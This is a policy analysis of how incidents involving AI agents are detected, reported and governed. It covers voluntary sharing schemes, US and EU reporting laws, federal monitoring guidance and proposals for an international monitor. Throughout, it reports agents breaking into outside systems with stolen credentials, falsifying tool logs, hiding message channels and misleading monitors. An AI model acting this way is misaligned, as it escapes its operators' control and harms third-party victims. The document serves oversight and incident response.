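*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into system-related factors (such as a model's training data), contextual factors (such as a prompt injection) and cognitive factors (such as a misunderstood request). To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the agent's tools, according to the paper. Existing incident reports rely mostly on public information, which leaves out sensitive records such as the agent's reasoning and browsing history.

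The supplier's case could have several explanations, and each depends on records that somebody else probably holds.

| Possible explanation | Record that would support it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Training had rewarded the model for getting past obstacles | Documentation of the model and its training | The model's developer |
| A web page had given the agent new instructions | Everything the agent read, in order | The operator |
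| The agent had misunderstood its task | The task, its limits and the agent's written reasoning | The operator |
| A tool gave the agent more access than the operator intended | The tool's settings and permissions | The operator or the tool's supplier |

SAFE members would have to preserve many of these records, including prompts, traces of the agent's steps, tool calls, identities, permissions and credentials. TinyFish's *what the evidence list actually defines*, an article on a software vendor's site, lists nine categories, including records of human approval. Those records matter because investigators cannot tell from an agent's own log why people let it continue. For example, a report on OpenAI's June alert would need to include what the responders knew and whom they told.

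TinyFish objects that an institution that requires a fixed list of evidence will fail to recognise incidents that lack it. The danger is greatest for targets, which will rarely have an agent's prompts. SAFE could avoid this by using separate forms for targets and operators. Targets would report addresses, times with a time zone, credentials used, changes made and any text the agent left. Operators would report the model and its version, the software running it, the task and its limits, the full transcript, and what staff did after each alert.

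Requiring operators to preserve evidence also asks less of them than requiring them to hand it over. An operator could keep the full transcript, send SAFE a summary, and release particular passages if the analysts needed them. Because the operator would choose what others saw, SAFE would need a way to check that the summary was fair.

### Two older ways of sharing

Developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum's *Progress Update* says members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. The exchange also covers signs of attack and worrying capabilities, such as the ability to act autonomously. The Forum describes the exchange as a success and says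 its legal and technical arrangements keep shared information confidential and protect intellectual property.

Outside AI, US companies in industries such as banking, electricity and health care have run information sharing and analysis centres since around the turn of the century. A bank that sees a suspicious internet address can send it to its centre, whose staff can circulate it to other banks without naming the source. Each item has a colour-coded label showing how widely recipients may share it. In July 2025 the White House proposed a similar centre for AI.

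| | SAFE (proposed) | Frontier Model Forum | Sector centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | Alliance members, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Mistral and Hugging Face | Developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Companies in one industry |
| What they share | Incidents and near misses involving AI | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models | Signs of attacks on the industry |
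| Main gap for tracing an agent | Several leading developers have not joined | Most targets are not members | Members rarely hold the operator's records |

SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the alliance had more than 120 members in August, including the cloud company Cloudflare, Intel, BlackRock and Visa. Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reports that Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had still not joined in October, although Google and OpenAI had signed the open letter that led to the alliance. Asked about OpenAI's absence, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, Mark Weatherford, replied that hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them. He did not say whether OpenAI was one of them.

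In July, Hugging Face would have been in one group and OpenAI in the other. Connecting the two exchanges might therefore achieve more than enlarging either. Microsoft belongs to both, and Amazon, which has contributed software to the alliance, apparently does too. But a company cannot simply pass on what it learned in confidence, so the exchanges would need an agreement with each other. That agreement could start with a list of contacts and permission to forward addresses, times and fingerprints of stolen credentials.

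If SAFE did not forward reports to the Forum and the sector centres, people would have to report the same incident to each of them separately. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the same problem with flaws in AI models. Developers keep several inboxes for different kinds of report, and someone who finds a flaw that affects several models has to report it to each developer.

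The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Info Sharing Incident Reporting Incident Response* (2026) warns that mixing continuing information sharing with formal incident reporting can produce schemes that are poorly scoped, hard to enforce or damaging to cooperation. This warning applies to SAFE, which combines deadlines and duties to report with a promise of confidential learning without blame. It has some force, because a company facing a deadline and a public report will have lawyers check every sentence. SAFE could reduce the problem by sending technical traces to members at once and handling the account of what went wrong separately.

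### Why firms keep incidents to themselves

Julien Soriano, a security executive at Nvidia, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that companies wanted to share. The alliance is relying on the security industry's habit of exchanging information about threats, but that information usually concerns an outside attacker. SAFE would ask an operator to describe its own failure, which is harder to volunteer. Weatherford conceded to Tech.eu that some participants will ask whether sharing is best for their company.

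The greatest risk to an operator is a lawsuit. The victim's lawyers would want any preserved transcript, because it could show that an agent had recognised that a system was real and carried on, or that staff had seen an alert and ignored it. Axios notes that SAFE has no formal safe harbour, a rule that would protect companies from legal consequences when they report incidents.

The drafters modelled SAFE on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots and other aviation workers in the United States report safety problems. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* argues that SAFE lacks what made that system work. Pilots send reports to NASA rather than the aviation regulator, NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator gives the pilots immunity from penalties. The system has collected more than a million reports without exposing anyone's identity. The immunity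 covers inadvertent violations but not accidents or crimes, yet it still gives pilots an incentive to report, which SAFE cannot offer operators.

Nvidia's Justin Boitano also compared the software that runs an agent to an aircraft's flight recorder. Crash investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board use flight recorders and have legal powers to obtain evidence. Aviation's reporting system is separate and relies on what people choose to say about incidents and near misses. US law keeps the board's conclusions about the cause of an accident out of damages suits. SAFE would ask for evidence as detailed as a crash investigator's, but without the immunity offered to pilots or the legal protection given to the board's conclusions.

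A full safe harbour would require legislation or an agreement with regulators. A broad one could let a company escape liability for an incident by reporting it. Lawmakers could instead protect only the report, so that victims could still sue over the incident using evidence obtained elsewhere. The draft should also specify what government observers can read, because a company may hesitate to report to SAFE if a regulator can see its name.

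Companies also worry about their reputations, and confidential first reports would help with that. The 30-day public report would expose them more, but members would publish it "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive. A nervous company could use that exception to delay almost indefinitely. By contrast, Sean McGregor, who launched the AI Incident Database, argues in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for the harm done by the least responsible. He may be right about the industry as a whole, but the first company to report is embarrassed alone while its rivals share the benefit. Compulsory reporting would remove that disadvantage.

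Competition law discourages some exchanges between rivals. Two developers can presumably compare an intruder's internet addresses without much risk, but an incident report might also reveal when a model will be released, and a joint decision to delay products could attract a regulator's attention. A transcript can also expose trade secrets, such as what an unreleased model can do and how a company's tools work. A neutral body that receives the reports, removes names and passes on only the traces that others need would reduce both risks. The promise of neutral governance therefore matters for more than public confidence, because members would be trusting SAFE with information about their competitors.

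### What depends on the 2015 Act

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is the closest thing to a safe harbour in US law. It encourages companies to share defensive measures and cyber threat indicators, the technical details that help others recognise an attack. The Act covers sharing between private companies as well as with the federal government (Riley, *National security depends on reauthorized cyber-threat sharing law*), so it could apply to SAFE.

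A company that follows the Act's rules cannot be sued for sharing an indicator, and competitors do not break antitrust law by exchanging indicators for security purposes. Indicators given to the government keep their trade-secret protection and are exempt from public-records requests. In return, companies must remove personal details they know are unrelated to the threat.

The supplier's first report would probably qualify for much of this protection, since it consists of addresses, a misused account and signs of how the intruder got in. It is less clear whether the operator's full report would qualify, because its prompts, approval records and account of why staff ignored an alert may explain the incident without helping anyone to recognise an attack. Even for material that qualifies, the Act protects only the sharing, so a victim could still sue the operator over its agent's break-in.

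Congress has not renewed the Act for the long term. It was due to expire in September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse twice, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). One lapse came during the 2025 government shutdown. DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026) reports that a temporary funding bill then moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026. Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State called such short renewals counterproductive in The IT Nerd's *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (2026).

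The House of Representatives has passed an annual defence bill that would extend the Act through 2035. The bill would also add a legal definition of AI and require the government to remain able to share indicators in real time, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders on 1 November to keep that provision. In the Senate, homeland security committee chair Rand Paul insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

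On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, began the process for a Senate vote on a package that would fund the government and might include the defence bill. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that the text was still under negotiation. The package could carry the ten-year renewal or, as in September, another short extension. If Congress passes neither by 11 December, companies may still share indicators, and anything they shared earlier stays protected, but the Act would no longer protect new reports. A cautious company's lawyers might then want to review each report before it went out, which could delay warnings that other members need quickly.

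## Government guidance, reporting duties and proposals for an international monitor

SAFE could only hold its members to rules they had accepted. Governments can make reporting compulsory, but the most detailed US guidance on unauthorised AI activity is also voluntary. The guidance, published on 16 October 2026, sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It came from NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure.

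The work goes back to the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for adding AI incidents to existing response doctrine (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*). The agencies write "super intelligence" instead of "AI" because a recent executive order requires the new term in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The term therefore does not imply that the systems are smarter than people.

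### What counts as a control incident

The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking significant, uninstructed actions that compromise limits the operator had set, explicitly or implicitly, to define the task or keep humans in charge. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* explains that uninstructed actions are those that neither the operator nor any adversary told the agents to take. A near miss is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

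A control incident does not require harm. The British institute's agent broke its operator's limits when it used false identities to push a malicious code change, so the case was a control incident even though the maintainer refused the change. Under SAFE's draft, the same event would probably count as a near miss because the attempt failed. Totals from the two schemes would therefore not be comparable.

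The word "significant" leaves the operator a lot of discretion because the definition gives no number. A single polite email to a maintainer probably isn't significant, while 13,000 edits to a wiki probably are. The Medicare case is harder to classify because the agent got past a limit set by the Australian government, and the definition refers to limits set by the operator. The case qualifies if OpenAI implicitly expected its agents to respect other people's access controls. That is the sensible reading, but a company that wanted to keep its count low could dispute it.

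### From monitoring to restart

The agencies ask operators to monitor four layers, and the July incidents left evidence in all of them.

| Layer | What the operator can watch | Example from July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Written reasoning and output | An OpenAI agent noting that it had found other agents |
| Harness (the software around the model) | Tool calls, including refused ones | Agents falsifying the record of their own tool use |
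| Host machine | Programs, files and accounts | Agents taking administrator control of the package server |
| Network | Connections and data leaving the system | Data leaving a British test machine through an anonymity network |

Operators should also place decoys where no agent should go, and keep agents away from the monitors and their logs. National Law Review also advises treating the text a monitor reads as a possible attack on the monitor, because an agent could write something in its reasoning that misleads an AI monitor.

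Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reads the guidance as a warning against relying on AI alone to watch AI. METR's president, Chris Painter, had told Congress earlier in October that developers now rely almost entirely on AI monitors because of the volume of data. The sentence Johnson quotes is narrower than that reading, since it concerns testing the controls with both people and AI before using them. After an incident, though, the agencies want people to verify the key facts and any AI cross-check to come from a different family of models. This division of work is realistic because people cannot read every transcript but can check the few facts on which a decision to restart depends.

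When a monitor detects unauthorised activity, operators should automatically stop the affected runs and pause similar agents. They should then save the evidence, including the logs, the model's weights and the test environment, because an agent may not behave the same way again. They should also cancel any credentials the agent accessed, rebuild the systems it compromised and remove hidden message channels.

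OpenAI's conduct in June and July differed from this guidance in several ways. Its staff let the run continue after the alert of 27 June. After the outage in July they rebuilt the package server, but agents were using a new message board within two days. The agencies advise operators to replay the incident against the repaired controls before restarting. If OpenAI had done this on 6 July and included the agents' messages in the replay, it could have learned that the new server still let agents write to each other. Senior leaders are also supposed to approve a restart after hearing the risks, but this would have helped only if the June finding had reached them.

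For incidents during training, the agencies also ask for recovery methods that neither reinforce the unauthorised behaviour nor make it harder to detect. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it going online, the model may learn to stay offline, or it may learn to go online in ways the monitor does not catch.

The last three practices cover notices to the people affected, to government and to the public. Operators should send CISA the cyber-security reports the law requires, and voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses, explaining why the agent acted as it did. According to The Vanguard USA's summary, they should tell the public "as early as feasible", a phrase that sets no deadline.

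### Three objections to the guidance

The Mitiga executive who wrote in TechRadar praises the agencies for a first attempt but says they left out victims, identity records and incidents caused by adversaries. The published wording supports part of each objection.

The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents, and none of the organisations that agents broke into was doing either at the time. They say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy agents, but that does not help victims such as a wiki or a health portal. They do say operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties that were not its final target, such as the Modal customer in July. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the victim's own investigators.

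Victims lack advice on what to do next, though the executive offers some, such as searching for anything the agent left behind, including new permissions for outside applications, published packages or notes to other agents. He also tells organisations to make sure that AI developers can reach them. This matters because OpenAI's warning to Services Australia went to a public inbox, where nobody read it for a day.

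The complaint about identity records is right about monitoring, because the agencies' four layers do not include the systems that issue and check credentials. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies advise operators to give agents as few permissions as possible and to cancel exposed credentials. ExecutiveGov notes that they also refer readers to a CISA and NIST report on protecting identity tokens. However, the advice to cancel credentials covers only those the operator controls, so victims have to find and cancel their own. NIST is almost certainly aware of the problem, since ExecutiveGov reports that participants in its May workshop asked for closer control of the accounts and permissions that agents use.

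The third objection is correct about the definition and matters most in the first hours of an investigation. Suppose an operator finds that its agent has sent customer files to an unknown address. This is a control incident if the agent misread its task, but not if it obeyed an instruction hidden in a web page. The files have leaked either way, and the operator cannot tell which happened until someone has reviewed everything the agent read.

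There is a reasonable case for separating hijackings from cases of models exceeding their limits in the final record. As Eurasia Review argues, different causes may need different investigations, and a developer trying to learn how often its models exceed their limits does not want hijackings in the total. But whether anyone sends a first warning should not depend on the cause. Operators could report the event as soon as they find it, mark the cause as unknown, and classify it later.

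NIST may eventually close some of these gaps. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident-response guide and is considering separate parts for cyber-security incidents involving AI and for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions. NIST also plans to look at logging and at how organisations share technical evidence.

Voluntary guidance can gain some legal force before then. The lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, which would matter if a victim sued. They also advise companies to consider running investigations under a lawyer's direction so that the findings stay confidential. A company that follows this advice may be slower to give a victim the transcripts the agencies want it to share.

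### What the law requires

The European Union and California impose binding duties, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers the most capable general-purpose models, which it describes as posing systemic risk. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of frontier models. New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's.

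| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Developers of frontier models | Developers of frontier models |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by its model | Much the same as in California |
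| Deadline | Without undue delay; a voluntary code gives 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Recipient | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable public-safety authority | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
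| Duty to warn affected outsiders | No | No | No |

The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. Other laws can also require notices, such as privacy laws, which often require an organisation to tell people that their personal data has leaked. That duty usually falls on the organisation that held the data, so if an AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the company itself may have to notify the people affected.

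Most of the known incidents of 2026 would fall outside the American reporting triggers because nobody was hurt. The clause on deception comes closest to covering them. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. California defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's agents hid some of what they did in July, but it is debatable whether that made a disaster on this scale more likely.

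The European reporting duty also depends on harm, and it is unclear which kind, if any, the German wiki suffered. OpenAI reported the case to the European Commission either because it read its duty broadly or as a precaution. The Act did not require it to warn the wiki's host as well.

The laws require a developer to tell a regulator about some serious incidents, but not to tell the victim. Under the October practices, developers should tell the victim of any compromise, but this is voluntary. A short legal duty to warn affected organisations, with no requirement to show harm first, would fill this gap. Like the existing deadlines, it would start only when the developer discovered the incident.

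In its slides for the May workshop, which NIST published, the Frontier Model Forum, a developers' industry body, warns against reporting deadlines that leave no time for thorough analysis. It also warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The first warning is a much weaker objection to requiring a short provisional notice than to requiring a full explanation.

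### Talks in Washington and with Beijing

A national rule could replace the patchwork of American reporting rules, but the federal government has not proposed one. A presidential task force on AI met on 12 November. Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026), relaying a Reuters report, says that Emil Michael, who leads technology at the Defense Department, discussed progress towards national reporting standards for developers. The task force also considered encouraging operators of critical infrastructure to disclose attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. It announced no rule on who must report, what triggers a report or when it is due.

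The offer of legal protection would go to infrastructure operators, who would be the victims in most of these cases. That could bring in evidence from targets, which the October practices neglect. Developers would still have a reason to stay silent, because their reports could become evidence against them. A Senate bill would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA, but most victims of the summer's incidents were outside the Pentagon.

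Developers decide for themselves what to publish. OpenAI issued its promised framework for reporting misaligned behaviour on 16 September. According to Campus Technology, it covers unauthorised actions in both training and public use, and a case can qualify for publication even if it caused no harm. This threshold is lower than in any of the three laws. OpenAI cautions that individual reports do not show how often its models misbehave.

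The main development between governments is a channel for AI incidents, which the United States announced on 25 September after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The two governments also agreed to a continuing dialogue on AI, with the next exchange due by November.

Such a channel could be valuable when a victim knows it has been attacked but not by whom. Schneier's remark that an attack on Hugging Face by a Chinese model would have caused an international crisis describes such a case. Washington could ask Beijing whether a Chinese developer had lost track of an agent, and Beijing could ask the same about US developers. But a government can only pass on what it knows. Between 13 and 20 July, the US government could not have told anyone that the intruders belonged to OpenAI, because OpenAI did not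 know. The channel therefore depends on operators detecting incidents and promptly reporting them to their own governments. In the United States, such reporting remains mostly voluntary.

### Seven indicators and a warning scale

Even if governments received every report, someone would have to judge what the reports meant together. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, published in February 2026 by the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts decide in advance which behaviours would be worrying (indicators), then look for documented cases of them (indications). Choosing the indicators beforehand makes it harder to explain away a bad sign later.

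The seven indicators draw on different kinds of record, and many of those records are private.

| Indicator | Meaning | Where most of the evidence would be |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing a misaligned goal while appearing to comply | The operator's records of the agent's reasoning |
| Manipulation | Exploiting people, or working with other AI systems, to get round human control | Messages held by recipients and online platforms |
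| Deception | Creating false beliefs through false statements or omissions | The agent's statements, compared with logs of what it did |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement | The operator's logs |
| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions or help beyond set limits | Records of cloud providers and targets |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing the wrong objective in a new situation | The operator's record of the task, and training records |
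| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing alignment while in use | Repeated tests of the same system over time |

The think tank combines the indications into a single warning level. Level 0 means normal operation, with no indicators seen anywhere. The others are:

- **Level 1:** indications only in research or controlled tests
- **Level 2:** isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator
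- **Level 3:** several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different deployments
- **Level 4:** widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment and measurable harm
- **Level 5:** controls fundamentally compromised, corrections that fail, and harm at scale

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (6 August 2026) placed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic's break-ins and the British tests at level 2. The agents had affected real systems, and all the cases included unauthorised resource acquisition. The analysis lists 17 unsanctioned actions for the British institute instead of 19, but the error does not affect the rating.

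However, the British case fits level 2 poorly. The think tank itself interpreted the case as combining unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation, and the description of level 4 includes three indicators in one case. The agent also edited its earlier activity to look harmless, which seems like strategic concealment. The case belongs at level 4 if any one of the features listed there is enough, but not if all are required, because the incidents were not widespread and the British institute found no resulting harm. The published summary of the scale does not specify how many of these features a case needs.

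One could also argue for a lower rating, because level 1 covers behaviour seen only in controlled evaluations and all three sets of agents were being tested. The think tank treats the incidents as having reached production because the agents entered systems in everyday use. That fairly describes what happened to Hugging Face, but it bases the rating on where the agent ended up rather than where its operator had put it to work. Because the same facts can support level 1, 2 or 4, two careful analysts could issue very different warnings.

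The rating also depended on what companies had disclosed. On 6 August neither the wiki nor the Medicare breach was public, although both had happened by the end of June. Those cases, together with later disclosures, make a good argument for level 3. A scale that relies on public disclosures will therefore lag behind events.

The think tank could fix these problems by publishing worked examples for each level, saying whether the features are alternatives, and giving the date of the evidence along with the rating. It could also recommend actions for each level. It promised later publications on reducing the risk, but a cloud provider told today that the level had risen from 2 to 3 would have little idea what to change.

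### Arcadia's federated monitor

Bollinger and colleagues propose an institution to collect the evidence that such a scale needs. Their monitor would be international and independent of AI developers and of any single country. It would be federated, with linked teams in several places instead of one central agency. The teams would gather open-source intelligence, which is information that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as posts, public code and internet registration records. The proposal models this work on that of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons. IAEA analysts compare what states declare with trade data, scientific papers and satellite images.

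The researchers are concerned about two dangers. An agent could escape and gather resources for itself, or an agent that an organisation deployed legitimately could gradually exceed its role while the staff who should be checking it pay less attention because it is useful. They consider the second more urgent because it can happen with existing systems. Their example is the coding agent that caused the 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business when it deleted and rebuilt a live system after being asked to fix a routine bug.

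The German wiki shows how the monitor might work. If a team that watches public sites for odd activity had noticed the posts in early June, it could have established that the writers behaved like AI agents, but not who ran them. It would then have passed the posts and addresses to a government's AI safety institute. The institute could have asked several developers in confidence to search their logs, so the team would not have needed to see any company's data. OpenAI might have had its answer within days, about three months before the story became public.

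The proposal relies on that second step more than its summary suggests. Bollinger and colleagues say that the three most promising kinds of trace can be followed without AI companies' cooperation. But they also say that many of the most revealing records are private, and that open sources alone cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. Under the proposal, AI safety institutes would provide access to private records.

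### Money, private records and the willingness of states

The warning scale is cheap to run because a few analysts can rate published incidents, but the monitor would cost far more. Bollinger and colleagues consider lasting funding from outside the industry the most important single measure, and believe that philanthropic money could start the work now. It probably could, since the Loss of Control Observatory began on a modest scale with government support. Keeping the work going is harder, because a foundation can change its priorities after a few years and a monitor is most useful when it has a long record of normal activity.

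The monitor also could not afford to review logs on the scale that the companies do. OpenAI's review of its own logs costs more than $500,000 a day, so a $10 million grant would pay for less than three weeks of it. An independent monitor would have to choose a few leads and ask whoever holds the relevant records to search them. The IAEA does not depend on donors for its core work because its member states pay assessed contributions. An AI monitor could seek the same arrangement, but the governments that paid for it would also gain influence over it.

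Both proposals depend heavily on developers' willingness to share private records. The Institute for Security and Technology's August analysis ends with open questions about what the test prompts had told the agents and who else had been affected, which only the companies and testing bodies could answer. Arcadia's monitor could at least send its questions through a safety institute, but developers could still refuse if the institute had no power to demand records. The new reporting laws do not solve this, because they require only the most serious cases to be reported to regulators. A better rule would require developers to answer specific queries, such as whether an address or phrase appears in their logs, without having to hand over the logs.

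States may be the hardest partners to win over. Besides reading public sources, the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear sites, under agreements that states have signed, to look for material that can be weighed and counted. An AI monitor that relied only on public sources could raise suspicions but could not confirm or dismiss them. States would have reason to refuse inspections, since inspectors who could read agents' logs might learn about military projects or a national company's next model. Other governments may also hesitate to share evidence with the United States while one of the two agencies that receive its voluntary incident reports is the NSA, an intelligence service.

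Governments would give up less by joining a federated monitor, because each could keep its raw records to itself and send others only an address to search for or the answer to a query. Cooperation so far has been similarly limited. OpenAI told the Australian authorities about its agents' break-ins directly, without a treaty or an international body.

A duty to notify would demand less of states than inspections, and nuclear policy offers a precedent. Under a convention that states adopted in 1986, after the Chernobyl accident, a country must notify others of a nuclear accident that could send significant amounts of radiation across its borders. An equivalent for AI could require a government that learns an agent has entered systems in another country to warn that country's government. States might accept this duty more readily than inspections because they would keep control of their own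 records. It would still miss incidents that the operator didn't notice or hid from its own government.

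## Coverage gaps across the cases

A duty to notify has no effect until somebody notices an incident. In most of the known cases from 2026, a record that could have revealed the activity existed long before anyone responded.

Three kinds of gap can cause such a delay. A missing record means that nobody recorded the activity. An unread record means that the evidence existed but nobody examined it. An undelivered finding means that somebody noticed the activity but the party that needed to know heard late or never. Several cases involved more than one gap, so the table gives the one that seems to account for most of the delay.

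| Case (2026) | Where the agent ran | Who held the first signal | Who noticed it | Who could have acted | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four Anthropic break-ins, from January | Hacking tests by Anthropic and a testing partner | Anthropic | Anthropic, from 23 July | Anthropic and its partner | Unread record |
| Use of strangers' Hugging Face accounts, May | OpenAI's training runs | OpenAI, and probably Hugging Face | OpenAI, apparently in its later review | Either company | Unread record |
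| German wiki, from May | OpenAI's tests, mostly through Microsoft's cloud | OpenAI and the wiki | A moderator, as spam; probably OpenAI staff in June; researchers in August | OpenAI, or Microsoft if warned | Undelivered finding |
| Medicare portal, June | An OpenAI training or test run | OpenAI | OpenAI, in mid-August | OpenAI and Services Australia | Unread record |
| Hugging Face break-in, July | OpenAI's hacking tests | OpenAI, from May | OpenAI staff, in part, in May and June; Hugging Face in July | OpenAI | Undelivered finding |
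| British tests, July | AISI's test machines | AISI | AISI, after about three days; a maintainer saw the code | AISI and GitHub | Unread record |

The May activity on Hugging Face is less well known than the rest. OpenAI reports that on 13 May an agent searched for a file containing a Hugging Face user's access key, which was already exposed on the web. On 26 May other agents found six exposed keys and used them to create a repository. OpenAI has no evidence that the May activity was connected to the July break-in, but its agents were using other people's accounts on the site more than six weeks earlier. No outsider has checked OpenAI's account of these events, which predate the period that Wijk and colleagues investigated.

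The German wiki's moderator never told OpenAI about the posts, and OpenAI never told the wiki's host that the agents were its own. The moderator could do little alone. He restored the front page nine times, and according to Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*, at the peak he deleted about 100 pages a day while the agents created about 400.

No case in the table has a missing record as its main gap. This does not show that such gaps are rare, because an incident that nobody recorded could not have reached the table. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports a near miss, disclosed by OpenAI on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Nothing reached any outside system, so nobody would have known if OpenAI had not kept and read its own records. A record can also go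 missing because its owner deletes it before anyone reads it, as may have happened to the Medicare portal's logs.

The operator held an early signal in all six cases, which suggests that operators could close many gaps by reading the records they already have. But five of the six cases involve two companies that store full transcripts and have searched them since July. The table would not include a case at a small business that runs an agent and never checks its logs.

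Better coverage would not have fixed every failure, because in June and again in September OpenAI received an alert but did not stop the run promptly.

### What another observation point adds

Suppose an operator's monitor catches 50% of real cases, cloud providers catch 40% and targets catch 30%. These rates are illustrative, because nobody has published real ones. If the three are independent, a case that the operator misses is no harder than any other for the provider or the target to catch. The chance that all three miss a case is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.21, so together they catch 79% of cases.

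| Illustrative arrangement | Real cases caught, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Operator alone | 500 |
| Operator and cloud provider, independent | 700 |
| All three, independent | 790 |
| All three, dependent on the same logs | Possibly only 500 |
| All three, independent, but 300 cases pass none of them | 553 |

When all three monitors depend on the same logs, the weaker two may catch only cases that the strongest has already caught, and an agent that falsified those logs could defeat all three. The volunteers who looked for OpenAI's agents on other websites had a similar problem. Many of them started from the same wiki data, so their searches add much less coverage than the same number of independent searches would.

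Some observation points complement each other, so together they do better than independent ones would. An agent that uses an anonymity network hides its address from the target, but its traffic may stand out to the operator, as it did at the British institute. Agents on the German wiki discussed using Tor, one such network, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. If they had all posted through Tor, the researchers could not have traced them to Microsoft's cloud, but OpenAI might have detected them more easily.

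Evidence about the July break-in also came from outside the two companies' investigations. In SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, a threat-intelligence team reports that its monitoring identified two public repositories where the agents were storing files. The monitoring automatically catalogued 544 items and retrieved 510 of them, including commands and stolen files. The uploads span 8 hours and 36 minutes, or 8%, of an attack that lasted about 108 hours, so these records could be used to check part of the companies' accounts but not to replace them. The team's system had recorded uploads from 11 July onwards, but the records played no known part in identifying OpenAI on 20 July.

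The last row of the illustration matters most for deciding where to spend money. If the operator raised its detection rate from 50% to 70%, the total would increase from 553 to about 610. Monitoring half of the 300 cases that had passed no observation point would instead increase it to about 670. This assumes that the newly monitored cases are as easy to detect as the others, which may be optimistic because some operators deliberately avoid monitoring.

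### Where current schemes do not reach

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest to monitor when they run on private machines. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other developers' models, including open-source ones, will soon be about as capable as those in the July attack. OpenAI could link its agents to the attack on Hugging Face because they ran on its own systems and left files that its staff could search. A developer has no such files when someone else downloads its model and runs it on a private machine.

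Hardware may not be much of an obstacle either. A reader commenting on Hugging Face's disclosure claimed that GLM-5.2, the open-weight model the company used for its investigation, runs on "4 sparks", presumably Nvidia's small desktop AI computers. Nobody in the comments appears to have verified this, and a model running on desktop computers may still be too slow for a large attack. But an agent running on them could avoid both the cloud provider and the inference provider. In the illustration, only the targets' 30% would remain unless the owner was monitoring the agent.

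Small cloud providers leave a gap in coverage even when they are willing to help. The proposal for detecting split training runs assumes that fewer than ten companies can host the training of a frontier model. But an agent's tools need only an ordinary server, which far more companies rent out. A warning sent to the ten largest would miss the other providers, some of which may have nobody on duty at weekends.

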